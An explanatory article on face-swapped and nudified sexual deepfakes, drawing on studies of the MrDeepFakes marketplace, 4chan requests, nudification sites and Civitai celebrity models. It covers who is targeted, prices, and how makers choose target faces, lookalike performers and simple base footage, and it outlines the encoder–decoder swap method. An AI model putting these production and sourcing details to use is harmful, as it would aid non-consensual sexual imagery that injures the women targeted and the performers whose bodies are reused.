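# Face-swapped pornography and memes: how the footage is chosen, who is harmed, and what platforms and laws do about it

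## What does a face swap take from each person?

A face swap is a picture or video in which machine-learning software has replaced one person's face with another's. The body, the clothes, the room and the way the person moves stay as the camera recorded them. Film studios use the technique, and so do people who make jokes and satire, but most of what circulates online is sexual. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry estimate that 98% of online deepfakes are sexual, and the person whose face appears has usually not agreed to it.

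The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, with "fake". It started as the username of somebody who posted face-swapped pornography on Reddit in 2017. People now use it for almost any convincing image, video or voice that AI produces, so "face swap" is a more specific term for what was faked.

### Two people and one piece of footage

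Every face swap combines the face or likeness of one person, called the target, with the body of another, called the performer. The base video is the footage of the performer before anyone alters it. The performer is typically a pornographic actor in a sexual face swap, but may be a film star, a singer or a stranger from a viral clip in a meme.

Han and colleagues use "target" for the person whose likeness is abused out of context. They prefer it to "victim" because they do not want to disempower people who face abuse. They add that sex workers whose bodies appear in face-swapped videos without consent are also harmed, but leave that group to future research.

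Engineers have overlooked performers too. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe a collection of more than 100,000 face-swapped clips that Facebook built to train detection software. Facebook paid 3,426 actors, who all agreed to have their faces manipulated, so both the faces and the footage came from people who had consented. The researchers point out that another dataset of the time had 100 consenting participants but took its base videos from the internet, with unclear rights. A face swap needs consent from both the person whose face is used and the person in the footage, and it is easy to stop after getting one.

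The phrase "source video" has two opposite meanings. Engineers who build face-swapping software usually call the face the source and the footage the target, as do Dolhansky and colleagues, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey of the methods. Researchers who study abuse often do the reverse. For example, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, describe a swap as moving a target's face onto a source image or video. Creators' forums call the footage the "destination video". Han and colleagues adopt that term in places, but they also write "source video" for the same footage when they summarise one forum's rules. If a singer's face is swapped into a pornographic clip, either the singer or the clip could therefore be called the source. "Base video" avoids this ambiguity, and Facebook's researchers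 Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) used it in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* to describe an early version of their collection.

Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery means realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. US federal law calls such an image a "digital forgery" when it looks authentic. Image-based sexual abuse is the wider category, which also includes real intimate pictures taken or shared without consent. "Deepfake pornography" remains the everyday phrase, but Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that activists object to it because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy. That objection is strong for the person whose face is added, but the word is often accurate for the original video, since the performer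 may well have agreed to make pornography, though not to have it used in a face swap.

### One encoder, two decoders

The method that made face swaps famous uses two kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses a cropped picture of a face into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder draws a face from that code. Training involves running many pictures through both networks, measuring how much each redrawn picture differs from the original, and adjusting both networks to reduce the difference.

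Call the performer A and the target B. The classic design has one encoder, E, for both people, and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. If x_A is a picture of A's face and x_B a picture of B's, training pushes the networks towards

D_A(E(x_A)) ≈ x_A  and  D_B(E(x_B)) ≈ x_B.

So far nobody has swapped anything. The networks can only copy A as A and B as B. The swap comes when the software feeds in a frame of A and sends the code to the wrong decoder:

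swapped face = D_B(E(x_A)).

Read from the inside out, the formula encodes a frame of the performer, then passes the result to the decoder that draws the target. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) gives the same formula, in different letters, for the network that the Reddit user published.

The swap produces B's face with A's expression, rather than a blur of the two, because D_B draws only B during training. It can store B's constant features, such as the shape of the nose or the colour of the eyes, but the code must supply whatever varies from picture to picture, such as a head turned to the left, a half-open mouth or light from one side. The same encoder also serves both people, so its codes tend to describe a turned head in the same way for either person.

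A face swap takes the pose, expression and lighting from footage of one person, A, and the facial appearance from another, B. One method uses a single encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each, trained only on that person's face. The encoder captures the pose, expression and lighting in an image, and the decoder draws its own person's face to match. To make the swap, an image of A is encoded and passed to B's decoder. If A's chin is down, with eyes closed and light from the right, the result shows B's face the same way.

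The identity comes from the target, while the expression, head position and lighting come from the performer. The body and setting also come from the performer's footage, because they never enter the network. The software crops out the face, redraws it and blends it back into the original frame, as *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) explains. According to *DFGC 2022* (2022), the report of a contest in making and detecting swaps, the area around the head also comes from the footage. The sound usually does too. Dolhansky and colleagues recombined their altered frames with the original audio and treated voice changes as a separate operation.

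Training tends to produce this split between the two people but doesn't guarantee it. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* calls the explanation "heuristic", which seems right. Some of the performer's identity can pass through the code into the finished face, a fault that Mirsky and Lee call identity leakage. The result can resemble both people slightly.

The classic method trains its networks on the performer's face as well as the target's, because the encoder E has to encode both. The finished video doesn't show the performer's facial features, and the swap never uses D_A, the decoder trained to reconstruct them.

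Li and colleagues note that this design works only for the pair of people it trained on, so each new pair needs new training. Many later methods avoid this by using a face-recognition network to summarise the target's identity as a set of numbers, which they feed into a general model that can redraw almost anyone. Li and colleagues' definition of face swapping is the same across all five families of methods they review: moving one person's identity while keeping the other picture's pose, expression, lighting and background.

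### How much of the picture changes

Suppose a performer's face is visible throughout a 30-second clip and fills 5% of the picture. At 25 frames a second, the clip has 750 frames. A swap that replaces only the face changes 5% of the picture in each frame and leaves the other 95% as it was filmed.

The software then alters all 750 frames, redrawing 5% of the area in each and leaving the other 95% as the camera recorded it. Over the clip, the new material would fill 37.5 frames and the performer's footage 712.5. If the performer turned away from the camera for six seconds, 150 frames would not be altered.

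A face-swapped video can therefore be fake in 100% of its frames but only 5% of the picture. Even 5% may overstate the target's share. Under the size limit that Facebook's researchers set for the footage in their 2019 preview dataset, a face could cover at most about 3.5% of a widescreen frame. The swapped area also combines both people, since it shows the target's features making the performer's expressions.

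Viewers judge whose video it is by the face, though it is only 5% of the area, and by whatever name the uploader puts in the title. But the performer can still be identified from the other 95%. Mai and colleagues cite forensic research on recognising people by tattoos, skin marks and the veins and creases of their hands, and a face swap leaves all of these unchanged.

### What is and is not a face swap

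A nudified photo starts instead with an ordinary picture of the target, often from social media, which a nudification tool turns into a fake nude or sexual image. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of sexual images of real people on the message board 4chan, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) write that the face and background stay authentic and only regions of the body change. The altered body is invented, so the image has no performer.

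Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to pick out AI-generated images, but it tended to pass nudified photos as real because most of each picture was real. They had to train a separate classifier, which found 2,363 images that the general detector had missed. Face swaps also have the feature that misled the detector, a small synthetic patch in a real picture.

In fully generated images and video, software draws the entire scene, so no one has to choose a base video. The user may supply a written description, a photo of the target, or a personalised model, which is an image generator adjusted to reproduce one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) uses the term "deepfake models" for those that explicitly target an identifiable individual. Some services fall between full generation and face swapping, offering templates, which are ready-made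 clips or scenes into which the user inserts a face or photo.

Face reenactment is easy to confuse with a face swap, but it keeps the target's own picture or footage and animates the face with somebody else's expressions. It can make a politician appear to give a speech. The word "source" already has several meanings, and Mirsky and Lee use it both for the person who drives the movement in a reenactment and for the person who supplies the face in a swap.

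| Technique | Face | Expression and movement | Body | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Target | Performer | Performer | Base video |
| Nudified photo | Target | Target, in a still picture | Partly invented | Target's own photo |
| Fully generated video | Target, redrawn | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Face reenactment | Target | Another person | Target | Target's own picture or footage |

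The differences between face swaps and fully generated images matter for the law as well as for vocabulary. Mai and colleagues observe that a face swap may inherently contain a real person's likeness, because the maker has to start from one. A fully generated image may show someone who doesn't exist or who only resembles a real person, and then an investigator must first work out whether it depicts anyone real.

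### Reddit, 2017

The idea is much older than the software. Dolhansky and colleagues trace face swapping in photographs back more than 150 years, and Mirsky and Lee date the first more automated systems to between 2004 and 2008. Reddit already had a forum for fake celebrity pornography where, according to The Daily Dot, users superimposed stars' faces onto adult models' bodies, but they had no cheap way to do this convincingly in video.

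Towards the end of 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" supplied a way to swap faces in video. Anderson dates the creation of a dedicated forum to 2 November. On 11 December, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) brought the technique to a wide public through Motherboard, VICE magazine's technology site. Cole's example was a video that put a famous film actress's face on a pornographic performer's body. The man behind it told Motherboard that he was a programmer with no expertise in machine learning who had "just found a clever way to do face-swap".

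By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of these forums had packaged the method into an application that ordinary users could run without his level of skill. Ding and colleagues report that the forum had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it that February.

The first videos mostly showed actresses and other famous women. Within weeks, VICE reported that users were also posting videos of former high-school girlfriends and other private people who didn't know their faces had been copied. Other hobbyists used the same technique for jokes, such as music videos that all starred one film actor. Either group could switch to the other use with the same software by picking a different face and clip.

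## How do creators choose the face, the footage and the performer?

Most of what researchers know about how creators choose whom to put into which clip comes from MrDeepFakes, a website that has since closed. It was the largest open site of its kind, and its members discussed these choices in public. It opened eight days after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, and it took in many of that forum's users. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) describes the site's early history. Anyone could watch sexual face swaps of famous women there, and in the site's own forum members learned the technique, shared material and paid each other for videos.

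Han and colleagues at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, published the fullest study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In October and November 2023, they used a program to copy titles, descriptions, view counts, the names that uploaders attached to each video, forum posts and member profiles from the site's public pages. They collected details of 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, along with 8,198 forum threads. The uploaders had named 3,803 different people as targets, and the videos had more than 1.5 billion views.

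The researchers downloaded no videos or pictures and contacted no members. Although that was reasonable, since the videos themselves are the abuse, it meant they could count the targets by name but not the performers. They also read only public posts in English. Most haggling over price happened in private messages, and members may well have used them for requests they knew were against the rules.

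### Whose faces

The ten most popular targets each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while more than 40% of all targets appeared in only one. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who together accounted for over 95% of the videos, and recorded their gender, occupation, nationality and social media following.

Of the targets that Han and colleagues analyzed, 95.3% were women. (This counts women in any job, which is how they describe the figure later in the paper and which fits their other numbers. Their introduction wrongly limits it to actors and musicians, who made up 58% and 30% of the group, or 88% at most.) Just over a third of the group were American and 11% were Korean, many of the Koreans being singers in pop groups. The twenty most frequent targets were all well-known actresses or popular American or Korean musicians.

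Han and colleagues suggest that creators choose actors partly because there is so much good public footage of their faces. HuffPost, which interviewed six women in 2019 about deepfakes of them, gave the same reason why celebrities were targeted before private women.

The supply of footage can't be the whole explanation, though. Male film stars appear in as much footage as female ones, yet men were less than 5% of the group. Politicians are often on camera, but Han and colleagues found only 43 political figures among the 1,942 people, about 2%. The amount of public material seems to determine which women a maker can easily use. The preference for women comes from what makers and viewers want to see.

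Audience demand does not fully explain which faces makers chose. The site's Korean category held about 7,600 videos, with a median of 9,300 views each. Its Indian and Bollywood category held only 2,900, but their median was 35,100 views, compared with 14,300 across the site. The comparison is rough because older videos have had longer to collect views, but a maker who cared only about views would have made more Indian videos and fewer Korean ones. Han and colleagues also found that 657 accounts had uploaded over 95% of the videos, so the tastes of a few hundred people strongly influenced whose faces appeared on a site with 611,000 member profiles.

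Timmerman and colleagues studied the same forum earlier, from its opening until August 2021. They looked at the collections of face pictures that members shared so that others could make videos of the same person. These covered 455 people, half of them American, and 31% were men. That is a much larger share of men than Han and colleagues found in the finished videos, and neither study can settle why. Members may have gathered men's faces for film scenes and jokes, though there was little open demand for non-sexual videos: 98.5% of the request threads that Timmerman and colleagues counted asked for sexual material. Or few people may have used the collections of men's faces, which drew less than half as many views on average (614 against 1,361).

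Both studies describe one website, but the preference for women also appears elsewhere. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 96% of the more than 2,000 personalised models it analysed in detail depicted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) covers a site where users post rewards for images they want. Of 321 requests there for images of real people, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. Only 24 of the 321 were openly sexual, so women were about nine in ten targets even among the requests that weren't.

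| Source | What the researchers counted | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1,942 people most often seen in the site's videos | 95.3% |
| Timmerman and colleagues | 455 people in shared collections of face pictures | 68.8% |
| *Deepfakes on Demand* | More than 2,000 personalised models | 96% |
| *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* | 321 requests for images of real people | 90% |

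### The celebrity rule

MrDeepFakes called itself a celebrity site, and its rules allowed sexual deepfakes only of celebrities. Among other requirements, the rules defined a celebrity as someone with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or more than 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch.

Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people, or 14%, fell far short by this measure. The researchers found no online presence for 29 of them and no account that met the minimum for the other 242.

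The oddest case is a group of 38 newscasters from Guatemala who had few or no followers on social media but appeared in more than 300 videos. Two users posted all of these videos, and both described themselves as specialists in people from Latin America. The women's fame outside Guatemala doesn't explain the choice, but the two users' interest in the region does, and television gave them plenty of material.

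The 14% could be too high, because a follower count measures social media use as well as fame. A film star who retired before Instagram existed might fail the test, and Han and colleagues point out that some women may have deleted their accounts because of the deepfakes. The figure could also be too low, because they checked only the half of the targets who appeared most often. The remaining 1,861 appeared in very few videos each, and private people are more likely to be in that half. Han and colleagues think their count is probably a significant underestimate, and an underestimate does seem more likely than an overestimate.

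Enforcement was weak by design. Administrators said they checked every upload from ordinary members, which took several days, but 488 "verified" makers could skip the check. To become verified, applicants had to give evidence that they made their own deepfakes, explain how, and have no warnings on record. Han and colleagues list no requirement to show that anyone in the videos had consented.

The rules on requests were also loosely followed. Buyers had to name the celebrity they wanted, and requests for anyone else were banned. In the sample of paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, 11% did not name the target, and eight of those buyers said openly that the target was not a celebrity. One wanted a video of a girl they liked, and another wanted one of their own partner. Verified makers offered to make both, and the second buyer later posted a warm review of the finished video.

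Moderators did step into a different thread, where a buyer wanted a deepfake of themselves and offered to prove consent. A moderator warned that some makers would ask for verification, and that nothing would stop a dishonest maker from posting the video publicly online. The person who asked for a partner's face, by contrast, got a video. Another request in the sample appeared to seek sexualised images of children. Nobody answered it publicly, but no moderator removed it.

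Women who weren't public figures were targets from the first weeks of deepfakes on Reddit. In 2018 IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* reported that one person had collected a classmate's pictures from social media. In 2019 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that anonymous users of deepfake boards and private chats said their targets were co-workers, classmates and friends. HuffPost described a forum request for a sexual video of a 24-year-old Canadian woman, with a link to her YouTube channel. A video appeared four days later. She learned of it from an acquaintance and didn't know who had made it.

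### What buyers gave as their reasons

By November 2023 the forum held 830 paid requests for videos and 411 unpaid ones. Han and colleagues chose 263 of the paid requests at random. Two researchers separately labeled each request for motives, details of the target, what the buyer offered and what the buyer wanted from a seller, then settled their disagreements. Their initial agreement was fairly good, at 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

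The study groups the motives under three headings. The first is sexual gratification without the target's consent, which buyers expressed openly in 23.7% of requests. Most of these buyers had never met the women they asked for, unlike people who post an ex-partner's real pictures out of spite. Two still wrote as though they had some relationship with the target, and one of them claimed to love her just as she was.

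Popova (2019) argues that the feeling of closeness to a celebrity is not enough to explain deepfakes, and that researchers need to find out what deepfakes mean to the people who make, share and enjoy them. The forum sample supports her caution, since only two of its 263 posts involved that feeling.

The second heading is power. One buyer gave two reasons for wanting a video of a woman: her looks, and a "huge ego" that the video might deflate. Another wanted the younger face of a woman who had gone into pornography, and added that the maker might give her a cut of the profits since she probably needed the money. (Han and colleagues paraphrased the posts so that nobody could trace the writers, so the wording isn't exact.) All the buyers in this group got replies from interested sellers, and no one criticized them. Han and colleagues rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since the matching label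 in their coding applies to only two requests, or 0.8% of the sample.

The third heading is the most surprising, and Han and colleagues present it as new to research on online abuse. In 7% of requests, the buyer described the video as a contribution to the community. Typically the buyer had looked for videos of a particular woman, found none, and offered to pay for one that everybody could enjoy. A smaller number (the paper gives both seven and ten) treated deepfakes as art and their makers as artists.

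Buyers' talk of popularity and art may have been partly a way to bargain. Telling makers that a video would be hugely popular gives them a reason to accept the job, perhaps for less money. In one of the posts about art that Han and colleagues reproduce, a buyer who can't afford an extravagant price hopes to find an artist who shares the vision. But Timmerman and colleagues found members describing deepfakes as a young art form in ordinary forum discussions from 2018 to 2021, where nobody was buying anything, so the idea was also part of how some members saw themselves.

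Most buyers gave no reason for their request. At most about a third of the requests in the sample fell under the labels for pleasure, power, community or art. The rest stated only whom and what the buyer wanted.

The researchers had also prepared labels from earlier research on image-based sexual abuse, including revenge, bullying, blackmail and damage to someone's reputation, but none of the 263 requests fit any of them. This forum may have attracted a different kind of person, or people may have avoided stating such motives in public posts on a site that bans private targets. The result therefore can't show that deepfakes play no part in revenge or blackmail. Four requests discussed ethics in some way, and two discussed the law.

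### What a video cost

Han and colleagues give an average price of $87.50, based on 58 posts. To reach those 58, they searched 2,863 paid requests and replies for currency symbols, found 184 posts that mentioned money, and discarded spam and irrelevant ones. About a third of the quoted prices were $100 or more, and one in eight was at least $200.

The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video, and the seller excluded one kind of scene. The highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a professional effects artist would charge to make a film scene by hand. A buyer had requested the scene, and the moderator had said it was so complicated that AI couldn't make it. Longer videos cost only slightly more. Among the 31 posts that stated both price and length, the correlation between the two was 0.29, so length accounts for under a tenth of the variation in price.

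Older press reports give lower figures. Users who made videos on request told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the going rate was about $20, and one maker interviewed by HuffPost listed prices of around $15 to $40. These figures don't show that prices rose, because they come from other places and from a handful of people. Han and colleagues could not tell whether prices on the forum had changed.

Moderators told buyers to distrust anything under about $50, calling such work "cheapfakes". The moderator who argued this most strongly also sold custom videos, and so had a financial interest in the advice. But buyers' requests showed a similar split between cheap and high-quality work. Simple apps offered quick, cheap swaps, and buyers came to the forum for what the apps did badly. They explicitly asked for high quality in 12% of the sampled requests.

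According to Han and colleagues, some buyers would pay more for a video with two targets, difficult camera angles or a male target. The evidence of a higher price for men is very thin, because only one buyer in the coded sample offered extra for that reason. Han and colleagues attribute the higher price to scarcity. Almost all the demand was for women, so members had shared fewer collections of men's faces and knew less about which male performers would suit which target. That explanation is plausible, but men's faces weren't all that rare, since an earlier study by Timmerman and colleagues found 142 men in the shared face collections.

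### Which clip, and whose body

Researchers have no count of the performers, or of the studios or amateur sites the base videos came from, but they do have the forum's lengthy discussions about choosing faces, footage and performers. Makers and buyers seem to have considered how much public material existed of the target, whether a performer resembled her, how simple the scene was, and what the buyer wanted to see.

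Resemblance matters because a face swap keeps the performer's hair and build, and a viewer who knows the target will notice if they don't match. MrDeepFakes had a forum section for pairing celebrities with pornographic performers. Reddit users had discussed such pairings before the ban. Timmerman and colleagues sorted 1,256 threads from the Reddit forum by topic, and 18% fell into a group where people asked for particular targets or discussed whom to swap a target onto.

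People looked for lookalike performers before face-swapping software existed. VICE describes Reddit communities that had shared "doppelganger" pornography for years, and IBTimes UK reported that their members looked for performers who resembled friends, former partners and celebrities. The videos themselves were unaltered. A moderator of one such forum asked users to think about how someone might feel if they found their picture there, which suggests that at least the moderator saw the problem.

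Face swapping turned the habit of searching for look-alike performers into a step in production. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (January 2018) relayed a Motherboard report that people were using web services to find pornography with performers whose faces resembled a woman they knew. It added that some revenge-porn sites had already been doing this by hand. HuffPost reported in 2019 that photo search engines existed for this purpose, but declined to name them.

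A stranger can choose a performer because she looks like the target. The stranger uploads a picture of the target, and software returns the performer as the nearest match. The performer has no connection with the target and no way to know about the search.

In two requests in the coded sample, buyers mentioned resemblance directly and were ready to pay more or wait longer because a suitable body was hard to find. Another buyer named both the target, who was herself a porn performer, and the lookalike whose body would be used, and wanted a kind of scene the target had never made. Han and colleagues counted 65 sex workers among the 1,942 most frequent targets, about 3%, so the same person can be the performer in one face swap and the target in another.

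Creators also choose scenes for their simplicity. Early users, including one quoted by IBTimes UK, complained that face swaps worked well only in simple videos. By 2023 these limits had eased but remained. Scenes that hid part of the face or showed it from awkward directions were harder to fake, and sellers charged more for them. When the buyer with the impossible film scene asked for help, a second moderator advised choosing a simpler scene or preparing to spend a lot of bitcoin. Technical difficulty therefore steered makers towards certain footage, and so towards certain performers, for reasons unrelated to the performers themselves.

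Taste also influenced these choices. One buyer wanted a maker who specialised in "classic" deepfakes of the 1970s and 1980s. A verified maker, who was also a moderator, replied that their speciality was closer to putting today's celebrities into 1970s pornography, and that they might take the job if a suggested celebrity inspired them. The performers in such films worked decades before anyone could have asked them about face swapping.

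In 31 of the 263 requests, buyers offered their own material, either pictures of the target or footage for the body. Some had private collections, and some had filmed musicians at concerts, which could provide material for sexual videos of those musicians.

### The rule about abuse

MrDeepFakes had a rule against content that "depicts celebrities in a negative manner", such as scenes of rape, abuse and humiliation. Users who broke it received a warning if the base video was "professional porn" and were banned if it was anything else.

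The distinction between professional and amateur footage has some logic, because a violent scene in professional pornography is supposed to be acted, while an amateur recording may show a real assault. But the rule protects the celebrity's image. Its only link to the performer is the assumption that anyone in professional footage agreed to what happened.

That assumption is sometimes false. A VICE investigation found that a set of images circulating among deepfake makers came from pornography companies that women had accused of abusing or deceiving them. One company told women that their videos would go only to collectors in New Zealand, then published and sold the videos in the United States. Footage like this would have counted as professional under the forum's rule.

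The site didn't enforce the rule well. Han and colleagues searched the videos' text for words related to violence, assault, rape, abuse and humiliation, and got 1,017 results, or 2.4% of all videos. The true number could be higher, because a keyword search misses videos with bland descriptions, or lower, because at least one of the search terms names a type of scene that need not involve abuse. Even if only half the results broke the rule, that would be about 500 videos on a site whose administrators said they reviewed uploads.

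Some of these videos put the target's face on the abuser. Han and colleagues point out that this not only sexualises her without consent but also shows her committing a crime. The base video determines what the target appears to do, so a creator can use it to slander her as well as humiliate her.

### A technical question

Timmerman and colleagues read 148 threads from the forum's general discussion area to see how makers talked about all this among themselves. They also wanted to interview makers, but their advertisement got more than 250 views and led to only one interview, so the threads are the main evidence.

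A vocal group of members thought it was wrong to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Others said that a video isn't violence, that people had been pasting faces onto bodies in photographs for decades, or that they would be flattered to be a target themselves. One maker said that he made pornography because people wanted it, and that he didn't find it especially arousing but was interested in the technology and the learning. Members opposed fraud, partly because they feared it would bring stricter laws.

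Newton and Stanfill (2019) found that attitude among developers as well. They studied the public pages where programmers collaborated on open-source face-swapping software and identified five themes, including "abstraction of human subjects", "disassociation from porn" and "indifference to harm". A developer who treats a sexual video as a test case for finding and fitting faces can spend months on it without discussing the woman in the video or the woman whose face is added. Newton and Stanfill argue that this technical focus disguises a hostile kind of masculinity. That is a strong claim about motive, and some programmers probably did just enjoy the problem, but their motives made little difference to the people in the footage.

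Forum members sometimes asked who owned the original clip, usually because they wanted to know who owned the deepfake. Some had put a lot of work into their videos and objected when others reposted them, or when a porn site removed them after a copyright complaint. One unimpressed member wrote that the celebrity's face had been taken without permission and the pornography presumably wasn't home-made, so a deepfake was like a rap song that took its music from one place and its lyrics from another.

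## What changes when a tool supplies the body?

A maker on MrDeepFakes had to find a clip with a performer whose hair and build would pass for the target's. Newer tools remove that search. A nudification tool generates a body to fit an ordinary photo, a template supplies a ready-made scene, and a personalised model can generate a whole picture from a written description.

Somebody still decides what the body looks like, but usually at an earlier stage, and often it isn't the person who wants the picture. Ding and colleagues mapped where these decisions happen by sorting more than a hundred sources, including research papers, news investigations and laws, into 11 kinds of technology with five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people find them, keeping the services running and collecting the money. Creation has three layers: the datasets used to train models, the models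 themselves, and the interfaces, such as websites and apps, where a user uploads a photo. The map contains no quantities, so it can't rank the layers by importance. But it does explain why someone using a nudification site, who sees only the interface, may have no idea whose pictures in the dataset shaped the body on the screen.

| Method | What the user supplies | Who chooses the scene | Where the body comes from |
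|---|---|---|---|
| Classic face swap | Pictures of the target and a base video | The maker | One performer |
| Nudification tool | One photo of the target | Nobody, since the photo sets the pose and background | A prediction learned from many people's pictures |
| Template | One photo of the target | The service, through its menu | A performer in stock footage, or a prediction |
| Personalised model | A written description | The user, in words | A prediction from a general image generator and its add-ons |

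### A body invented from one photo

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, noting what it advertised, what users had to provide and how it charged. They uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such a site, so their results describe what the sites advertise and can't show how well the tools work.

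Eighteen of the 20 tools offered to undress the person in a photo automatically. The software replaces the clothed part with a prediction, based on its training pictures, of what a naked body in that position would look like. The photo is its only source of information about the target's real body. A performer in a face-swapped video might recognise her own tattoo, but a predicted body draws on pictures of a great many people, none of whom could identify which part came from her.

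An undressing app from 2019 did not work on photos of men because its training had covered only women, according to a study cited by Ding and Suresh (2025) in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*. They also list public collections of sexual pictures from the web among the training material for early open-source tools.

Newer tools are usually built on a general image generator, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of the business by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity. These generators were trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures that programs copied from the web without human review. Researchers have found pornography, real intimate images of people who never agreed to share them, and images of child sexual abuse in several of these collections. Some of the pornography must be professional work, and performers who agreed to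 sell a scene did not agree to have it used to train software to generate bodies. None of these studies estimates how many performers this affects.

The services choose whose bodies their tools can draw, and most have chosen women's. Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in undressing women, and 14 mentioned only women or girls in their text. Half said in their terms that the user needed the consent of the person in the photo, and seven mentioned consent where a user would normally see it.

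Some sites may not even choose the model. Five of the 20 let their highest-paying customers connect their own software to the tool, so a customer could resell it under another name. Such a reseller chooses a supplier that has already decided what the bodies look like.

### What the business earns

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites where users could upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Together these sites had 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest had more than 9 million. The number of people is lower than the combined total, since someone who visits five sites is probably counted five times.

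The same researchers compare their count with a 2023 investigation by the analysis firm Graphika, which found 34 providers with 24 million monthly visitors. Their 2026 count has about five times as many sites and 1.7 times as many visitors. Some of that growth may come from broader criteria, because the 2026 count also includes face-swap sites and general picture editors that fail to block sexual use. It excludes general chatbots, though X's Grok became notorious for similar images that winter.

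Most sites give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. The Institute's researchers report prices as low as $1 an image in one place and 10 to 50 cents in another. The 20-site survey's researchers put the average at $0.64 in an article for USENIX, the computing association that published their study. They compare this with the $87.50 that makers on MrDeepFakes charged for a video, a difference of about 137-fold, which they describe as two orders of magnitude. But a custom video and a nudified photo are different products, so the comparison exaggerates how far the price of the same thing has fallen. The drop in the skill required is clearer, since a customer no longer needs to learn anything or persuade a maker to take the job.

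Total income is much harder to establish. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission of up to 40% for sending it paying customers. If that is true, those customers spent more than $6.5 million. But the claim comes from an advertisement recruiting affiliates, so the site has a reason to exaggerate.

The share of visitors who pay is unknown. If one visitor in a hundred spent $10 a month, the 181 sites would together take about $4 million a month. At one in a thousand, they would take about $400,000. Over a year, either guess would fit the multi-million-dollar economy that Ding and colleagues describe.

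There appear to be fewer owners than sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of sites that each seemed to have a single operator, mainly because their browser icons were identical. Different owners could have bought the same ready-made site, but this is a weaker explanation for the groups that also shared support email addresses or terms of service. One operator ran several promotional accounts on X, each for an audience of a different gender or sexual orientation. So relatively few businesses may be choosing the models, and therefore the bodies, for a large share of these customers.

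Customers don't need a forum to find nudification sites. Just over half of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over three months came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came through search engines. Social media brought under 4%, or 5.8 million visits, mostly from mainstream platforms. Newcomers to MrDeepFakes spent time among people who taught the technique and sometimes argued about its ethics, whereas visitors to a nudification site are asked for a photo and, eventually, for money.

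### A menu of scenes

Nine of the 20 sites in the 2025 study also let users place the target in a sexual scene chosen from a list. The shift in who chose the footage was clearest at the one face-swap site in the sample, where the service supplied a base video if the user didn't upload one.

A maker on MrDeepFakes who used a performer's clip typically made one video of one target. A face-swapping service can offer the same clip to every customer, so one performer's body could appear with the faces of many women, and neither she nor the targets would know.

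Individuals also offer menus of scenes. Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's board for adult requests between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Requesters post a photo, and people with the software, known on the board as "wizards", make the image or video for free. One maker told people in a thread to post a single picture, choose one of three scenes and wait. Six of the ten most productive makers who used a consistent name had opened at least one thread with similar rules.

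Some of these makers chose the targets as well as the scenes. One accepted only Asian women who weren't famous. Others wanted the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and said that more information would improve the chances of getting an image. Such a request puts a private person's name beside her picture on a public board, whether or not anybody makes the image. Cui and colleagues think the makers work for recognition and money. Some gave contact details for private commissions, so their free work also advertised their paid work.

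### A model of one person

Most personalised models are adapters, which are small add-on files for a general image generator. The person who builds an adapter chooses the target and the pictures of her. Anyone who downloads it can then describe a scene in words and get a picture of her in it. The user no longer needs footage and has gained control over the scene, so the idea that services now make the choice doesn't really apply here.

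*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" in the public catalogue of Civitai, a large site for sharing image generators and adapters. People downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, or about 430 times each. The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and a second site, and judged that 2,083 depicted identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women. The researchers did not generate any images themselves.

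The count of 34,439 depends on what uploaders chose to write, but a second study supports it. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected records of 231,252 models from the same site and found that about 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. Because the two studies cover nearly the same period, the second confirms the count but doesn't extend it to other sites or periods.

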